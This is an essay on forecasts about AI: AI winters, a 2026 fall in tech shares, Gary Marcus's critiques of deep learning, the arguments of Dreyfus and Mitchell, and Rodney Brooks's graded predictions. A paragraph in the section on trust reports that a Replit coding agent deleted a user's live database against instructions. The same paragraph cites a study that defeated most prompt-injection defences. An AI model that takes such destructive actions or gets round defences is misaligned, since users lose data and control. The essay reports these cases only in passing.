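*AI Winter Sets In*, a 2019 article from Andrew Ng's teaching company, deeplearning.ai, recounts how the AI companies of the 1980s lost their market. Much of the field's software ran on expensive computers built for the programming language Lisp, and cheaper personal computers destroyed the demand for them. The article argued that there was little sign of another winter because AI was already earning significant revenue. That conclusion was right, though Ng had an obvious interest in it.

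Large technology companies used deep learning in advertising, search and phones, and could pay for research out of their profits. DeepMind had cost Alphabet $570 million as of 2018, which worried some observers but was less than 2 percent of Alphabet's profit that year. In the 1980s, much of the money came from large programmes that the Japanese and US governments could cut when the results disappointed them.

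The methods also responded differently to spending. An expert system needed specialists to write more rules before it could do more. Companies could improve neural networks by spending more, and from 2020 they could estimate the improvement in advance. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that a standard measure of a model's error in predicting text fell in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of weights, as long as there was enough data. A model 1,000 times larger would therefore have 1,000^(−0.076) ≈ 0.59 times the error, a reduction of 41 percent. This is far less than a thousandfold improvement, so Piekniewski's doubt was reasonable, but reductions of this size brought abilities that people would pay for.

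Driverless cars support this explanation, because they earned almost nothing and extra computing power did not quickly make them safe. Still, the absence of one predicted winter is not enough evidence to show which cause mattered most. Low interest rates also made funding cheap until 2022, when AI investment fell.

### The fall in AI shares in 2026

Investors' moods can change much faster than research does. In August 2024, as technology shares fell, the Fortune journalist Goldman (2024) wrote in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* that the change in mood would be painful but "not a bad thing". Share prices recovered within months.

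The fall in autumn 2026 was larger. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, lost 5.5 percent and closed about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Investors' worries included financing and the returns on AI spending.

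This was a market correction, in which investors lowered the price they would pay for a share of future profits. In a winter, funders stop paying for the research itself, so laboratories close and students choose other subjects. Share prices can crash without a winter following. The Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, while internet use kept growing.

Two weeks after the November sell-off, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors were clearly still willing to fund AI. The technology had not stalled either, since Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared the next day.

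A long market downturn could still cause an AI winter, and the leading laboratories are in one way more exposed than they were in 2018. They now need so much computing power that they depend on outside investors and lenders to build data centres. If they could not raise that money for several years, they would have to train smaller models and lay off researchers, even if larger models would still be better.

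## The critics of deep learning and how their arguments fared

People who forecast an AI winter were mostly predicting what investors would do, while other critics argued about deep learning itself. The best known of these is Gary Marcus, who wrote about the limits of deep learning in November 2012, within days of a front-page New York Times story on it.

Critics argued that the press exaggerated, that the systems of the day were weak, and that the method could not get much further. They were largely right about the press and the systems but have so far been mostly wrong about the method, although they stated some of their claims so vaguely that it is hard to say what would refute them.

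### Marcus in 2012 and 2014

Two days after Markoff's story about deep learning appeared, Marcus (2012) answered it in the New Yorker with *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* He accepted that the work was important and had immediate uses, but called it "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". He wrote that deep networks had no way to represent causal relationships, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms, and no obvious way to make logical inferences. He thought they would probably struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling" and were a long way from using general knowledge about what objects are for. Nearly all of this describes the systems of 2012, and the description was accurate.

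Gary Marcus's January 2014 New Yorker article was mainly about press coverage of AI. Marcus pointed out that the "brainlike" machines in the news went back to the Perceptron, a simple neural network from 1957, which the New York Times had also greeted as a revolution. Deep learning's pioneers shared his complaint. Marcus quoted Yann LeCun, who had just taken charge of Facebook's AI laboratory, as saying that AI had "died" about four times in five decades because people made wild claims and could not deliver. LeCun advised journalists to ignore any start-up that boasted of "90% accuracy" on some random task.

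Marcus also tested Deeply Moving, a Stanford program that used deep learning to judge whether a film review was favourable. He gave it a sentence that listed a film's faults and then said the film sent you out of the cinema "on a cloud of rapture", and the program rated the sentence very negative. His collaborator Ernest Davis tried "This is not a book to be ignored", which the program also rated negative. Marcus added that the program could not paraphrase a review, as an intelligent sixth-grader could. Today's chatbots can do all of this easily.

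Marcus concluded that AI able to read a newspaper as well as a person was "a long way away". ChatGPT appeared less than nine years later, but he gave no date, so it is unclear whether that counts as a long way. In *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions in Artificial Intelligence?*, another piece from the period, he said that a program that could summarise an article "in a way that you trust" was nowhere near. Programs now routinely summarise articles, but trust in them has lagged behind. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists judge about 3,000 of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news, and the journalists found a significant problem in 45 percent.

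### The ten concerns of 2018

Marcus (2018) published the fullest version of the case, *Deep Learning*, in January of that year. He wrote that the method "may well be approaching a wall" and listed ten concerns, many of which he thought came from a single weakness. He illustrated that weakness with an experiment from 1997.

Gary Marcus had trained small neural networks to output whatever number they were given. The numbers were in binary, so 12 was 1100, and each digit had its own input and output unit. He trained the networks only on even numbers. They then reproduced some even numbers they had not seen but failed on every odd one, answering 14, for example, when given 15.

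Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the correct value for the last output unit was always 0 during training, and the network learned to leave that unit off. Given 1111, which is 15, it copied the first three digits and produced 1110, which is 14. Marcus concluded that such networks can interpolate, or fill in between examples they have seen, but cannot extrapolate beyond them.

The rules "copy every digit" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0" fit the training examples equally well. People prefer the simpler rule because they have seen copying before. Marcus reported that first showing the network odd numbers in another context did not help, but his networks were tiny.

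He also accepted that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. His case therefore depended on how much of the world finite data could cover, which he underestimated. Companies trained language models on so much text that few ordinary requests now fall far outside it, so the weakness remains but affects few of those requests.

In the table, a concern counts as overcome if current systems can do what Marcus said deep learning could not.

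| Concern | Marcus's example | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot naturally handle nested structure | A clause inside another clause | Overcome |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" | Overcome for most ordinary text |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | Freeing a rope from bicycle spokes | Partly overcome |
| Needs huge amounts of data | Learning a new word from one definition | Partly overcome |
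| Is shallow and transfers poorly | An Atari program that fails when the paddle moves | Partly overcome |
| Cannot tell causes from correlations | Taller children know more words | Partly overcome |
| Assumes a stable world | Google's flu forecasts missing the 2013 peak | Partly overcome |
| Is not transparent | Medical diagnosis | Still standing |
| Gives answers nobody can fully trust | A toy turtle mistaken for a rifle | Still standing |
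| Is hard to engineer with | No guarantees in new conditions | Still standing |

**Language and knowledge.** Marcus doubted that neural networks could represent nested clauses, because the networks treated a sentence as a plain sequence of words. Computer code and formal proofs have much deeper nesting, and one misplaced bracket can make them useless. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude ran to 17 million lines and passed every check.

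His evidence on inference was an experiment on 16 programs that answered questions about a passage. Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about an invented football game, cut their average accuracy from 75 to 36 percent. Programmers now rely on language models for far more inference than this, because a short request for a new feature leaves most details unstated. Fowler (2026) reports in *November Inflection* that, after almost four decades of programming, he stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 and left it to AI.

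Marcus's clearest mistake was about general knowledge. In 2018 he wrote that "no training set" would teach a machine how to get a rope out of a bicycle wheel. Later that year, in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus), he added that deep learning had no obvious way to take in facts such as "dogs have noses". He suggested that anyone who wanted machines to learn by reading Wikipedia should consider starting with something more compatible with the knowledge in it. Language models did learn such facts from training on Wikipedia and a lot of other text.

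His argument about scientific laws was better supported. He had complained that networks learned physics from raw data when they could have started from Newton's laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

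Marcus invented the word "schmister" for a sister aged between 10 and 21, and pointed out that people can use it immediately. A chatbot can too, but only after training on far more language than a child could ever hear. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion words and parts of words. A child who heard ten million words a year would need over a million years to hear that many.

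Transfer has also improved, but it too takes a lot of resources. In May 2025 Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the video game Pokémon Blue, with the help of extra software that described the game to it. It took hundreds of hours, while a child might need a few dozen, even though the internet is full of guides to the game.

Chatbots can explain that growing taller does not teach children words, though they may only be repeating explanations they have read. Coding agents give better evidence that AI can separate causes from correlations. An agent that changes one line of a program and reruns it to see whether the error disappears is doing an experiment, which is how people make that distinction.

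Deep learning systems still have trouble when the world changes. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and Waymo suspended its service after its cars stalled in the streets. Chatbots can search for recent news, but most do not update their weights during use.

**Trust.** Researchers have made some progress in explaining what networks do. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps inside one of the company's models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), but their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

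Attackers can still fool the models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against malicious prompts and defeated most of them more than 90 percent of the time. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a user's live database after the user had told it not to change anything. Companies build on these systems anyway, but they limit what the systems can access and test what they produce.

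Marcus's worries about reliability have held up much better than his worries about ability. This fits poorly with his conclusion that deep learning was approaching a limit, because unreliable systems can still improve quickly.

### How researchers replied

Marcus's 2018 paper drew angry replies within three days, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine-learning researcher, posted at least ten tweets calling it disappointing. He argued that translation networks did more than match patterns, because they represented a whole sentence in memory before producing it in another language. He added that they worked better than anything from older AI. In a tweet reproduced in The Next Web's *That’s not how any of this works*, he also objected that Marcus minimised successes such as ImageNet. These were fair points about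 what deep learning had achieved, but they did not address how it performed outside its training data.

LeCun wrote that Dietterich was "exactly right" and that Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations. LeCun also made the best technical objection, that Marcus might be confusing deep learning with supervised learning, which means training on examples that people have labelled.

Marcus's paper describes an idea LeCun favoured, in which a network learns from video by predicting the next frame, so nobody has to label the data. Marcus thought this useful but judged that it would not solve the problems on his list, and saw in it "no advance" towards open-ended inference. Five months after the paper, OpenAI published the first GPT, which learned from text in much the same way, by predicting the next word. ChatGPT was later built on the same basic idea.

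The pioneers did not foresee this clearly either. Synced reports that LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio agreed at a Montreal conference in October 2017 that deep learning research was no longer advancing quickly. Marcus's paper quotes Hinton as saying he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, which is still used to train language models.

LeCun and Marcus argued again in November 2018. By Marcus's account in Nautilus, LeCun said that someone who did not develop algorithms had no right to criticise. That is a poor argument, since an outsider's objection can be correct. But The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* shows that they disagreed little about the goal. LeCun wrote that since deep learning had not produced AGI, "it's quite obvious to everyone that we are missing something". He claimed only that deep learning would be part of the solution, which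 Marcus also believed.

Marcus also promised to eat his "proverbial hat" if anyone showed him a deep network that could "invent math and astronomy". AI has since produced a great deal of new mathematics, but no network has invented the subject from nothing. He did not say which of these he meant, so his condition has probably not been met.

A more useful version of the dispute concerned how much structure engineers should build into a network before training. *Deep Learning, Structure and Innate Priors* (See, 2018) describes a discussion of this question between LeCun and Christopher Manning of Stanford, held a month after Marcus's paper. Some researchers still shared Marcus's worry that the field was neglecting other approaches. *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (Tsimenidis, 2020), which appeared after GPT-3 was released, suggested that success "may have intoxicated the research community"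 and drawn scientists to easy applications. The concentration on deep learning did not stop progress, though nobody can know what other methods would have achieved with the same money.

### The debate with Yoshua Bengio

On 23 December 2019 Marcus debated Bengio in Montreal for two hours. Bengio had already granted much of the criticism. In a 2018 interview that Marcus quotes in Nautilus, Bengio said he wanted to build on deep learning and extend it to "reasoning, learning causality, and exploring the world". Marcus had written that there was no need to abandon deep learning.

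AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reports that the two men found common ground on hybrid systems, which combine deep learning with other methods. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, from Andrew Ng's company deeplearning.ai, calls the debate "remarkably civil" and says both men acknowledged that the two camps needed to work together.

Marcus and Bengio disagreed about the history of the methods and about what "deep learning" meant. The organisers' page, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, lists five further replies between 26 December and 1 January. Marcus called his first reply "The Deep Learning Pivot", and Bengio posted a definition of deep learning the next day.

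The quarrel over words affected the substance of the debate. Marcus later told MIT Technology Review that Bengio had said deep learning's only commitment was to be neurologically based. Under a definition that broad, a neural network with new components for reasoning would still be deep learning, so no critic could show that deep learning needed to be combined with other methods.

### "Deep learning is hitting a wall"

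Marcus repeated his forecast in March 2022 in an article titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. ChatGPT appeared eight months later. In 2024, Marcus judged his own article "right on the money" in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*.

He graded his own predictions generously, as Kurzweil had. Many of the entries he marked "still true" were descriptions of weaknesses, such as the lack of a robot housekeeper, rather than forecasts. He also wrote that driverless cars had seen "still no commercial rollout", although Waymo had opened its service to the public in 2020.

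The article's argument was better than its title. Marcus was right that OpenAI's scaling laws measured how well a model predicted text rather than how well it understood text, and that the laws were observations that might stop holding. But neither point showed that progress was about to stop. In 2024 he said he would soften the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all of them.

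### Is Claude Code a hybrid?

By 2026 Marcus was arguing that the field had adopted his view. His main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a language model writes programs, runs them and uses other software tools. After its source code leaked, Marcus wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that a central file had 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, and was built from rules of the form "if this, then that". This is symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write explicit rules. He concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" but because it is "neurosymbolic", a hybrid of neural networks and symbols. In a post that May, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and called its success "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001".

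Marcus has a case. In 2012 he praised systems that used techniques like deep learning as "just one element", and in 2018 he called it "one tool among many". The introduction to a podcast from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*, says he wants to "ditch LLMs", but this is the programme's summary and does not match what he wrote in 2012 and 2018. Some of his opponents did reject symbols. In his Noema essay, *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, he recalls a 2015 talk in which Hinton likened symbols to one of the biggest blunders in scientific history.

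Some readers replied that Marcus had redefined his claim. A language model surrounded by ordinary software is a much weaker idea than a new kind of AI that reasons with symbols. Marcus has often said that almost all the world's software is built on symbols, so under the weaker definition any product that contained a neural network would have proved him right.

He was more specific in 2018, when he expected deep learning to handle perception, such as recognising objects, and symbolic systems to handle inference and abstraction. Claude Code is closer to the reverse, because the language model reads the request, plans the work and writes the code, while the symbolic part runs commands and enforces rules. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program he also cites, fits his proposal better. Its hand-built engine does the logical deduction, and a neural network suggests points and lines to add to the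 diagram.

The timing also counts against his explanation of why Claude Code works. Anthropic released it in February 2025, but Fowler dates the turning point for AI programming to November, when the company released a better model, Opus 4.5, to run inside it. The organisers of SWE-bench, a test of repairing real programs, make a fairer comparison by running different models inside the same very simple agent. GPT-4o, from 2024, solved about 22 percent of the problems, and Opus 4.5 solved about 74 percent. Better training as well as greater size may explain the difference, but symbolic tools cannot, since both models had the same ones.

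In 2022, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning had put the question more clearly. They wrote in Noema's *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* that everyone in deep learning agrees human-like AI must manipulate symbols. The dispute is whether engineers have to build this ability in or a network can learn it. According to Data Science Central's summary, LeCun and Browning would not call a network that learned the skill a hybrid, while Marcus took their essay as a move towards his position. Language models have since learned to write code and proofs, which favours LeCun and Browning. In Marcus's favour, the models still do better when they can pass exact calculations to conventional software.

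### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had attacked AI in 1965, made an argument in 2012 that did not depend on the details of any method. It concerned the "first-step fallacy", a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's definition of the fallacy: the belief that "we have been inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI".

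Dreyfus concluded that early successes at limited tasks gave no reason to think human-level AI was closer, or even possible. Researchers treat each success as a step towards that goal, which assumes that more work of the same kind will eventually reach it. Success at a limited task cannot show that it will, because an obstacle nobody has noticed may lie ahead. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the researchers' claim to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree "was making progress towards landing on the moon".

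The comparison works because everyone knows that a monkey at the top of a tree cannot get higher by trying harder. Deep learning has so far kept improving, as larger models with more data and better training went from finishing sentences to writing software and proving theorems. Dreyfus thought the obstacle was common sense, but language models now answer most everyday questions that once seemed to require it. A long run of gains from one method is evidence that it can go further, though not proof. Brooks prefers to compare deep learning to an engine powerful enough for aeroplanes, which still cannot reach the moon.

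Dreyfus was right that improvement alone does not show where a method will end up. A scaling law, for example, does not show which point on its curve, if any, corresponds to human-level AI. But this justifies uncertainty rather than confidence that the method will fail, because someone could make the same argument the day before human-level AI arrived.

In 1965, according to *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, Dreyfus recommended a partnership in which computers did what they do best, processing discrete symbols. Alpöge and Claude's proof came from a partnership, but the computer also did much of the inventive work.

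### Mitchell's four fallacies

In 2018 Melanie Mitchell wrote that she had seen similar predictions of human-level AI fail and was certain the latest ones would too. The blog post *Melanie Miller says, “As someone who has worked in A.I. for decades”* (2018) quotes this in its title but gets her name wrong. Mitchell's 2021 paper gives better reasons for doubt by describing four mistakes that make people overconfident about AI, most of which sceptics can also make.

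One mistake is to assume that narrow abilities lie on a continuum with general intelligence, which Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy. Mitchell's examples include descriptions of Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 as steps towards something larger. Few later advances came from Deep Blue or Watson, but GPT-3 led directly to ChatGPT and to models with a much wider range of abilities. Sceptics make the reverse mistake when they take a narrow failure as proof of a general limit, for example by treating a program's error on one trick question as evidence against the whole method.

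Another mistake is to assume that tasks easy for people are easy for machines. Andrew Ng claimed in 2016 that AI could probably automate, already or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Mitchell answers that such tasks are often the hardest because people do not notice how complex they are, and robots' trouble with laundry supports her. But she put conversation among the hardest tasks about a year and a half before ChatGPT, and the designers of the Winograd test had similarly overestimated how hard pronouns would be for machines. Knowing that people misjudge difficulty therefore does not show whether a particular task is harder or easier for machines than it seems.

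Mitchell borrows Drew McDermott's term "wishful mnemonics" for words that make a program sound more human than it is. McDermott suggested renaming a routine called "UNDERSTAND" to "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still show that it understood something. Mitchell's concern applies to descriptions of AlphaGo, whose lead researcher said that the program "thought it would win". Benchmark names can also mislead, because a high score on a "reading comprehension" test may come from shortcuts in the questions.

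Replacing "understand" with a meaningless label such as "G0034" also tests sceptics' claims. When Marcus wrote in 2014 that Deeply Moving did not "really understand anything", he named things it could not do, such as paraphrase a review, so his claim can still be checked after the replacement. In 2024 he marked as "still true" that machines could not "genuinely understand human language", but he named no test they had failed, so the replacement leaves nothing to check.

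The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell quotes Hinton's suggestion that understanding documents at a human level would probably take networks with trillions of connections, and that "the hardware people" would provide them. She objects that human thought depends on the body and emotions, and cites research in psychology and neuroscience. But that research is about people, and it does not follow that a machine must think the same way. Programs without bodies now read documents, write software and prove theorems, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of her objection. A weaker version, that physical skills need physical experience, still fits the slow progress of household robots.

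## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions, graded every year

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who complained about Waymo's remote staff, published dozens of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every January since. Marcus and Mitchell rarely put dates on their doubts about AI, and Brooks's list is the best-documented forecast by any sceptic of the decade. His predictions about cars and robots have held up well, though many were too optimistic, and he was much worse at judging software. In most of his predictions he claimed only that something would not happen before a certain year, which is fairly safe.

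Brooks directed MIT's AI laboratory and then its successor between 1997 and 2007, and has started several robot companies, including iRobot (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

### Seven mistakes in predicting AI

*The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) explains the thinking behind the list by describing seven mistakes people make. For example, they overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, an observation Brooks credits to the futurist Roy Amara. They treat future AI as magic with no limits, so no argument can count against it. They also imagine one advanced machine appearing in an otherwise unchanged world, as Hollywood scriptwriters do. Brooks expected people to meet many annoying machines before any dangerous one, and to adapt along the way.

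Two more mistakes come from treating a program as if it were a person. Someone who can tell that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether you can eat one, but a program that labelled the same photograph in 2017 lacked that knowledge. Words such as "learn" and "play" make it easier to treat programs this way, as Mitchell later argued too.

Brooks also warned against assuming that growth will stay exponential. The memory in a $400 iPod doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256, because buyers had stopped needing more room for music. He thought the success of deep learning was "an isolated event", and that no law governed how often such events would happen. This part of the essay has proved the least accurate, since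 from 2020 companies could use scaling laws to estimate roughly how much a larger model would improve.

The last mistake is to expect machines to spread as fast as software. A company can release a new version of a program at almost no cost, but somebody has to buy every new car or factory robot. In 1987 a Munich team's van drove itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway, but thirty years later nobody had a large driverless service. Brooks thought real deployment might take four to six decades from that drive. After 39 years, driverless taxis operate in 15 American cities, so the low end of his range looks about right.

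### The list of 1 January 2018

*My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) covered self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. Brooks used three kinds of date. "NET 2025" means no earlier than 2025, "BY 2025" means by then, and "NIML" means "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050, when he would be 95.

Brooks chose his dates by asking how much of a technology already existed. He set distant dates for technologies that nobody had demonstrated even in a laboratory, and nearer but still fairly distant dates for those that existed only as prototypes. He then added time for people to adopt the technology, which he admitted he could still underestimate. For example, by his rules IPv6, a new internet addressing system defined in 1996, should have been universal by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it still carried only a small part of internet traffic.

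The table gives a selection, with the grades from his reviews of January and summer 2026.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's grade | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | Not before 2025 | Right | Waymo served 3 at the start of 2025 and 15 by October 2026 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Right, called early | Far from 50 in late 2026 |
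| Driverless taxis with any pick-up point, in part of one major city | Not before 2032 | Claims accuracy, because people help the cars remotely | Waymo offered something very close in San Francisco by 2024 |
| A robot that physically helps the elderly with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Right, called early | No reliable demonstration of even one such task by summer 2026 |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Open | Suction grippers much better, jointed hands only slowly |
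| A conversational agent with long-term context | Laboratory not before 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic | Arguably met |
| Popular press says the deep learning era is over | By 2020 | Right | A few such stories, but the era continued |
| A "next big thing" beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Right | Large language models, which are a form of deep learning |

In his summer 2026 review, Brooks graded seven dates early and retired the long tables, leaving 19 dates open. One of the early grades was riskier than he thought. He expected Waymo to grow from five cities to ten during 2026, and could not see how it would then multiply by five in 2027 to reach 50. But Waymo had already tripled to 15 cities by the end of October, so it would need to grow only slightly faster in 2027 than in 2026. Brooks will probably still be right, because many of the remaining cities get heavy snow.

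### What he says he missed

Brooks (2026) concluded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his list had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. In 2018 he nearly included a bad prediction, that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrency. Space travel surprised him most. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the time he wrote the list and 582 times eight years later.

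Brooks answered "No and yes" to the question of whether he had seen language models coming. He had predicted that a new big thing would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that somebody had already published the key idea. ChatGPT became famous in the winter of 2022–23, and the paper introducing the transformer, its underlying design, dates from June 2017. But he said he "had no idea it would be LLMs" and had been lucky on the date.

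This admission is candid, but it leaves out a worse mistake. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) compared GPT-3 to a ouija board, in which people see what they want to see, and wrote that its "random rants" would keep it out of any serious product. Some of his complaints were fair, such as that The Guardian's editors had assembled an essay "by GPT-3" from eight separate attempts. But within six months GitHub was testing Copilot, a coding assistant built on a descendant of GPT-3, and ChatGPT followed in 2022.

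In January 2024 Brooks wrote that another AI winter might be "just around the corner", a warning quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Private investment in AI rose sharply that year.

### The trouble with "no earlier than"

The 43 predictions in the original tables contain 53 dates. Of these, 36 are "no earlier than" dates and six are "not in my lifetime", so 42 can be wrong only if the event happens too soon, and are right if it never happens. Brooks (2020) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that he colours such a date green, for accurate, once the years before it have passed without the event.

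By summer 2026 he had settled 24 of the 36. In at least half of those cases the event still has not happened, so a forecaster who had written "not before 2100" would have scored just as well on them. His record therefore cannot show whether his dates were better than those of a more extreme pessimist. But Brooks was clearly more realistic than the car industry. He collected twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017, and found that 18 had come due by the end of 2025 and none had come true, though he judged these strictly too.

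The ten "by" dates are a harder test, and eight of them can now be graded. Four came true, although the deadline for one of these, academic criticism of deep learning "by 2017", passed the day before Brooks published it. Two predictions about space travel missed. Boeing first launched a crew in 2024 instead of 2022, and weekly tourist flights to the edge of space have not begun. The grades for the other two, about the press and the next big thing, depend on how the predictions are interpreted.

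Brooks recognized part of the problem and used pale blue to mark "no earlier than" dates that were technically right but whose events still showed no sign of happening years later. He also sometimes forgets his notation. In summer 2026 he wrote that his dates of 2030 and 2035 for a robot that can get around an ordinary home were "in real danger" because no laboratory had demonstrated one, but under his rules a lack of progress makes those dates more likely to be right.

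He also gave no probabilities. In 2018 a reader involved with Metaculus asked whether each date stood for, for example, a 50 percent chance, so that the site could use the predictions. Brooks replied that he was "100% sure" no event would happen before its "no earlier than" date. Taken literally, that allows no misses, but by 2021 he had admitted one. He had predicted that venture capitalists would not see through the hype about deep learning before 2021, and many did. If the San Francisco taxis count as a second miss, he was right on 22 of 24, or 92 percent. That is a good record, but it suggests he should have claimed about 90 percent confidence.

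### Two grades reconsidered

The taxi forecast is the most disputed, because Brooks himself has to judge whether it failed. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032. He did not call the forecast a miss, and that month he added a grade, "hemming and hawing", for things that appear to have happened early but not in the way everyone expected. He argues that the cars were supposed to drive themselves, while Waymo's can request help from a person.

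Brooks had not mentioned remote staff in his 2018 list. In a comment a year later, he ruled out people "operating" a car remotely, but Waymo's staff mostly advise the cars instead of steering them. He reasonably argues that paying these helpers reduces the savings from removing the driver. But in summer 2026 he agreed to count Waymo's service towards his 50-city prediction, where this didn't change his grade. Applying the same rule to his San Francisco prediction would change it to a miss.

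Brooks has two better defences. The prediction required "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points, and he reports that Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him at his door. He also wrote in 2018 that his milestones were about sustainable businesses, and Waymo may not be profitable. However, he used the word "profitable" in a prediction about parking garages and left it out of this one. A neutral grader would probably still call the forecast about eight years too pessimistic.

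It does not change for his related prediction that no major US city would have even a restricted driverless taxi service before 2022. The service Waymo opened in 2020 was in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix that few Americans would call a major city. Brooks made this objection too, and it is enough without the one about remote staff. (His 2026 tables give the date as 2021, apparently a copying error, although he says he has never changed the original text.)

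Brooks's grade for the "next big thing" depends on what he meant by "beyond deep learning". Language models are deep neural networks, so on a literal reading they don't qualify, and the prediction would still be open until the end of 2027. Brooks explained what he meant soon after publishing the list, in reply to a comment from Yann LeCun that deep learning was not going away and that Brooks should have written "supervised learning". Brooks said that he expected only the hype to burst, and that AI would have a new "poster child" within a few years. Language models fit that description well, and they also fit LeCun's correction because they learn mostly without labelled examples. Brooks gave this explanation years before the outcome, so it is fair to grade him by it, and his grade stands.

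He graded his prediction about the press more generously. As proof that the popular press had declared the deep learning era over by 2020, he cited an Economist article about AI's limitations, but its headline says only that people were starting to understand them. The December 2019 Mind Matters story, which said "the end is near", would have been a better example. Even if he was right that the press would declare the era over, the press was wrong that it had ended.

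In an online discussion of *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one reader wrote that a credible scorecard belongs on an independent site such as Metaculus. Using such a site would have settled the wording in advance, but it would not have made "no earlier than" forecasts any riskier.

### Machines and software

Brooks's predictions about physical machines were good, though progress was often even slower than he expected. Some readers called him a pessimist for saying that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent. He thought that from 2025 onwards a laboratory might show a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house, and he now doubts that anyone will do it this decade.

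Brooks's list hardly tests his judgement of software. Of the 14 predictions in the AI table, six are about what academics, journalists and investors would say or think, and six require a robot. Only two are about software alone, and one of them, an AI with a continuous existence like a mouse's, is not due until 2030.

The other is the conversational agent, which Brooks may have graded too harshly. In 2018 he predicted that an agent that "carries long term context" and does not fall into obvious patterns would be in use by 2025. In January 2026 he marked this as too optimistic because language models lacked a proper memory of events and did not keep updating themselves. But his prediction had required neither, and in April 2025 OpenAI had enabled ChatGPT to draw on a user's past conversations. An agent that looks up old chats has long-term context in the ordinary sense, even if it uses that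 context imperfectly.

Brooks's view of software is clearer in his 2017 essay, where he wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and that image-labelling programs had "no chance" of answering his questions about Frisbees. Both statements were true at the time. But he used the first to argue that AI able to improve itself was a long way off, and within about eight years some experienced programmers had stopped writing code by hand. In the post that contained his 2018 list, he also expected "point solutions for a long, long time to come", meaning separate systems for separate jobs. One language model can now write code, translate and answer those Frisbee questions.

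His argument about deployment helps explain the difference. He knew that software spreads quickly because each extra copy costs almost nothing, and he expected a good conversational agent to be widely used soon after its first demonstration. ChatGPT did spread that quickly, but he misjudged how soon the software would be good enough.

Brooks's newer forecasts will be harder to grade. He wrote in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025) that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, but he gave no test for "pathetic". When a reader had asked him in 2018 how to define a dexterous hand, he joked that he would know a dexterous robot when he shook hands with it.

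## How the record of failed forecasts entered the debate about timelines

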